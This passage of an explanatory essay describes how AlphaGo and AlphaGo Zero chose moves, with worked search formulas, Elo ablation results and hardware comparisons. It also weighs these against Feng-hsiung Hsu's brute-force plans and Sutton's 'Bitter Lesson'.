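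AlphaGo was also far ahead of other Go programs. Running on a single machine, it won 494 of 495 games against them, according to Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. It won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone even when giving it four handicap stones, the same handicap Yoda gave when he lost to that program.

### How the 2016 program chose a move

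AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks, which are programs with millions of internal numbers that are adjusted in training until the output fits a set of examples. One of them, the policy network, gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. DeepMind first trained it to predict the next move in 28 million positions from games by strong amateurs. On positions it had not seen, it predicted 57 percent of the moves, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system. A copy of the network then played against older versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. After a day of this, the copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original.

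The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. Training it on the human games failed because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to evaluate new positions. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on one position from each.

In a match, AlphaGo ran many simulations for each move. Each one moves down the tree as in UCT, but takes the move with the highest value of

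Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that took this move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move. As in UCT, n is the number of times this move has been tried, and N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position. The constant c, which DeepMind set to 5, determines how much weight the policy network has.

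Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position. The policy network gave one move a probability of 0.4, and the program has tried it 60 times with an average result of 0.30, so it scores 0.30 + 0.33 = 0.63. A second move has a probability of 0.1 and an average result of 0.25 over 10 tries. It scores 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70, so the simulation follows it. A third move has a probability of 0.001 and no tries, so it scores 0.05. Plain UCT would already have tried this move once, but AlphaGo would not reach it for several thousand more simulations.

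At the edge of the tree, the program scores the position in two ways. Suppose the value network gives 0.2, meaning a 60 percent chance of winning. The program also plays the game out to the end once, using a simpler policy that picks a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. If that playout ends in a loss, scored as −1, the program averages 0.2 and −1 to get −0.4 and adds this to the record of every move on the path. After about 40 simulations have taken a move at the edge, the program adds the resulting position to the tree.

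### Scoring positions

Hsu would have searched each local fight, but AlphaGo's value network evaluates a position without searching. One evaluation was nearly as accurate as averaging many playouts by the strongest policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

The 2016 networks did get some help with tactics, because their input included the number of liberties around each stone and whether a ladder would work. A ladder is a chase that can run across the whole board, and the program checked it with a small search of the kind Hsu had in mind. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) announced in October 2017, did without this help. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a network whose input is only the stones on the board and the recent history of the game. AlphaGo Zero learned life and death entirely by playing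 against itself.

The value network therefore disproved the Numenware post's claim that Go could have no adequate evaluation function, but it did not use the local searches that Hsu considered necessary. Its approach is closest to the one Boesch suggested, in which "a glance" might reveal whether a group lives when a proof is infeasible.

The result surprised Yuandong Tian, who built the rival program DarkForest at Facebook. His *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (2016) noted that conventional programs needed explicit analysis of life and death and of capturing races. Tian suggested that the same local patterns recur so often in Go that a deep network learns to divide the board into smaller problems and solve them separately. If so, Hsu was right that much of a Go position breaks up into parts, and the network exploited this with less computation. Tian added that researchers had not agreed on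 an explanation.

AlphaGo was still weak at exact reading. Lee's move 78 turned the game he won, but AlphaGo's evaluation still put it well ahead for more than ten moves afterward. Tian suspected the value network, because its training games were played by networks that often blundered in local fights, so some of the results it learned from were wrong.

### Narrowing the search

Hsu had rejected selective search because a program that imitates human pattern recognition competes with people where they are strongest. AlphaGo's policy network learned by imitating people, and the search relied on it heavily. Removing it lowered the single-machine version's rating by 813 points, more than removing either the value network or the playouts did. The search also worked better with the original policy network than with the stronger copy trained through self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed this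 was because people consider a more varied set of good moves.

AlphaGo never ruled out a legal move, but it could leave one almost unexamined if its policy network gave that move a very low probability. Lee's move 78 may have been such a move. DarkForest's policy network ranked it 31st, and Tian thought AlphaGo might also have ranked it low and so searched it too little. Hsu had warned of such blind spots in selective programs.

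Hsu's objection to imitation no longer applied to AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. DeepMind also trained a network with the same architecture on human moves. That network was better at predicting what people would play, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo's success also suggests that selective search failed in early chess programs because of their poor rules for choosing moves rather than selectivity itself.

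### Monte Carlo methods

Hsu's hunch about Monte Carlo techniques was wrong for the program that beat Lee. In the 2015 single-machine version, removing the playouts lowered the rating by 713 points, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. Playouts therefore evaluated positions better than the value network did, although the combination was far better than either. Tian's explanation is that the value network mattered more in quiet openings and the playouts in complicated fights.

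AlphaGo Zero kept the tree search but dropped the playouts, scoring each new position with its network alone. *Learning to Play* (2026) distinguishes three parts of Monte Carlo tree search: adaptive exploration, sampling to evaluate positions, and averaging. AlphaGo Zero removed only the sampling, which gave the method the name "Monte Carlo".

Hsu has a partial defence, since his article described Monte Carlo techniques as judging positions by simulated games, or playouts, and AlphaGo Zero didn't need them. It won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. But every AlphaGo version that beat a leading professional used playouts, including AlphaGo Master, which won 60 online games in a row against top players in January 2017.

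### Speed and hardware

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Their hardware figures support this if one counts only evaluations by AlphaGo's networks. AlphaGo used 176 graphics processors, each taking 3 milliseconds per position, so it could evaluate at most about 59,000 positions a second. Deep Blue searched 200 million a second, about 3,400 times as many.

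The comparison leaves out the positions that playouts passed through. Each processor thread could run about 1,000 playouts a second, and the match version had 1,202 processors. If every processor had run 300-move playouts continuously, together they would have passed through about 360 million positions a second, more than Deep Blue examined. The program spent very little computation on each of these positions, but counting them makes AlphaGo's speed advantage over Hsu's plan look less extreme.

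During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, or about 4,000 positions a second. Deep Blue was about 50,000 times as fast. Hsu thought a Go machine would need to search a trillion positions a second, about 250 million times AlphaGo Zero's speed.

Hsu's prediction was more accurate about special-purpose hardware. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee ran on 48 tensor processing units, chips that Google designed for neural networks. These were general enough to use in other Google projects, whereas Hsu planned chips that would generate and score Go moves. But like Hsu's machine, AlphaGo depended on hardware that did one kind of calculation very quickly.

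More hardware helped less than better networks did. When DeepMind went from 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs to 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, AlphaGo's rating rose by 250 points. A later change to the network's architecture raised the rating by about 1,200 points, with the same training games and search. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four tensor processing units when it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0.

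Its training still required resources that few groups had. KataGo, an open-source program, reduced that requirement. Its developer said in a NetEase interview that one high-end consumer graphics card could train a program from scratch to strong professional level in a few months. Hsu had hoped that university students could build a champion machine from reprogrammable chips, and KataGo made something similar possible by a different method.

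### How much the search added

DeepMind measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed by playing versions of the program against one another. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 and Fan Hui 2,908.

| Version | What it used | Tree search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, single machine, 2015 | Policy network, value network, playouts | Yes | 2,890 |
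| | Policy network, playouts | Yes | 2,416 |
| | Policy network, value network | Yes | 2,177 |
| | Value network, playouts | Yes | 2,077 |
| | Value network | Yes | 1,655 |
| | Playouts | Yes | 1,457 |
| | Policy network | No | 1,517 |
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | Both networks, playouts | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | Both networks, playouts | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | One combined network | No | 3,055 |
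| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | One combined network | Yes | 5,185 |

The versions that searched without a policy network still used simple move patterns learned from human games. Search with those patterns and playouts reached a rating of 1,457, about the same as the policy network without search, and both were weaker than Crazy Stone. The version that combined search, playouts and the two networks was more than 1,300 points stronger than either of those versions.

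By 2017 the network had improved enough to play at a rating of 3,055 without looking ahead. At that rating it would win nearly four games in ten against the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, but only about one in fifty against the version that beat Lee. Search added 2,130 points. Learning alone had therefore reached roughly professional strength, but the program still needed search to play better than the champions.

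These ratings come mostly from games between programs and may not carry over exactly to games against people. According to Tian, the AlphaGo team rated the version that beat Lee at about 4,500 after the match, which would have made even one loss unlikely. The later paper lists its rating as 3,739. Tian pointed out that versions of the same program can share weaknesses that never show up when they play each other.

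No Go program without a learned evaluation is known to have reached professional strength. AlphaGo without its value network came close, with a rating of 2,416 on a single machine, which Tian equated with a top amateur of 7 or 8 dan, but it still had a learned policy network. In March 2016, six of the eight finalists in a computer Go tournament in Japan, including the older programs Zen and Crazy Stone, used deep neural networks. By then hardly anyone was still trying to build a top program without them, so the absence of such a program is only moderate evidence that it could not be done.

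Few measurements have been published of how newer full-board networks play without search. On the 9-by-9 board, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) trained a network to score positions, then used its scores in the tree search of an independently trained program, MiniZero. MiniZero became stronger with the same 200 simulations per move, so better evaluation was still improving search, at least on the small board.

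### Could minimax search use a learned evaluation?

The value network removed the main obstacle to alpha-beta search in Go, which raises the question whether Hsu's search would work with DeepMind's evaluation.

Hsu estimated that a search with null-move pruning would have to score 8 million final positions. At 59,000 evaluations a second, the hardware from the Fan Hui match could do that in a little over two minutes, fast enough for tournament play. By his estimate for alpha-beta pruning alone, it would take about 34 years. The method would therefore depend on null-move pruning, which had made Magog play worse. A better evaluation might have fixed that, but there is no published full-board test at this scale.

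Recent work on other forms of minimax search, which assumes each side chooses its best move, is encouraging but doesn't settle the question about Go. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (Cohen-Solal, 2025) compared search methods on 22 games, using evaluation functions learned through self-play. With ten seconds a move, two versions of Monte Carlo tree search did significantly worse than alpha-beta and the other minimax methods in every game. The best method on average was a form of unbounded minimax, which keeps extending the line that currently looks best.

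The comparison excluded the search method of AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, because that method needs a policy network. The evaluation functions also came from Athénan, a system designed around unbounded minimax, which may have favoured that method. *Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Minimax and Descent Minimax* (2026) cites a direct comparison in which Athénan learned at least thirty times faster than AlphaZero over training periods practical for ordinary research groups. That is an advantage for minimax, but it does not show that the method would beat the strongest full-board Go programs.

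Such a win would not vindicate brute force either, because unbounded minimax is selective, following promising lines and neglecting others. Cohen-Solal found that a different method did best in five games, but it was also selective, using alpha-beta only on the moves that had looked best in an earlier search.

### Learning or computation

DeepMind presented AlphaGo as an alternative to brute force. In *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote that traditional brute-force methods "don't have a chance in Go", but they defined these as building a tree of all possible sequences of moves, which Hsu had never proposed. Their better argument was that AlphaGo needed to examine far fewer positions than Deep Blue because it chose and judged them better.

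Murray Campbell, Hsu's colleague on Deep Blue, also emphasised evaluation when he spoke to The Verge before the Lee match. The interview survives as Techyes' *Deep Blue developer speaks on how to beat Go and crack chess*. Campbell said a moderately good chess player can write a useful chess evaluation in a few hours, and he credited DeepMind with using machine learning to find a better way to evaluate Go positions. He also said the Deep Blue team had known that pure brute force would not be enough even for chess.

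Campbell thought search mattered much more in chess than in Go, and doubted that AlphaGo's approach could produce the best chess program. AlphaZero beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, in 2017, so he had underestimated how far learning could make up for less search. Twenty-five years after the Kasparov match, he told AI Business (*25 Years Ago Today*) that machine learning had driven most of the progress in AI since then. No comment by Hsu on AlphaGo has turned up.

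Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a different lesson in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that can use ever more computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. By his account, Go researchers spent years using human knowledge to avoid search, and most of that effort became irrelevant once programs searched effectively at scale. He also credited learning from self-play. Kasparov took a similar view of AlphaGo, telling Business Insider that it was "still brute force but you have elements of deep learning".

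AlphaGo Zero supports Sutton's argument about human knowledge, since it became stronger after DeepMind removed the human games and the hand-chosen inputs. That argument also favours Hsu over the Go programmers who relied on expert rules. But it does not support Hsu's particular method, because Sutton counts learning as a way to use computation, and Hsu's plan included no learning.

AlphaGo Zero searched far fewer positions in training than Deep Blue could have in the same time, but it used far more computation to evaluate each one. Its strongest version played 29 million games against itself over 40 days. At 1,600 simulations a move and about 200 moves a game, that comes to roughly 9 trillion positions, which Deep Blue could have searched in 13 hours.
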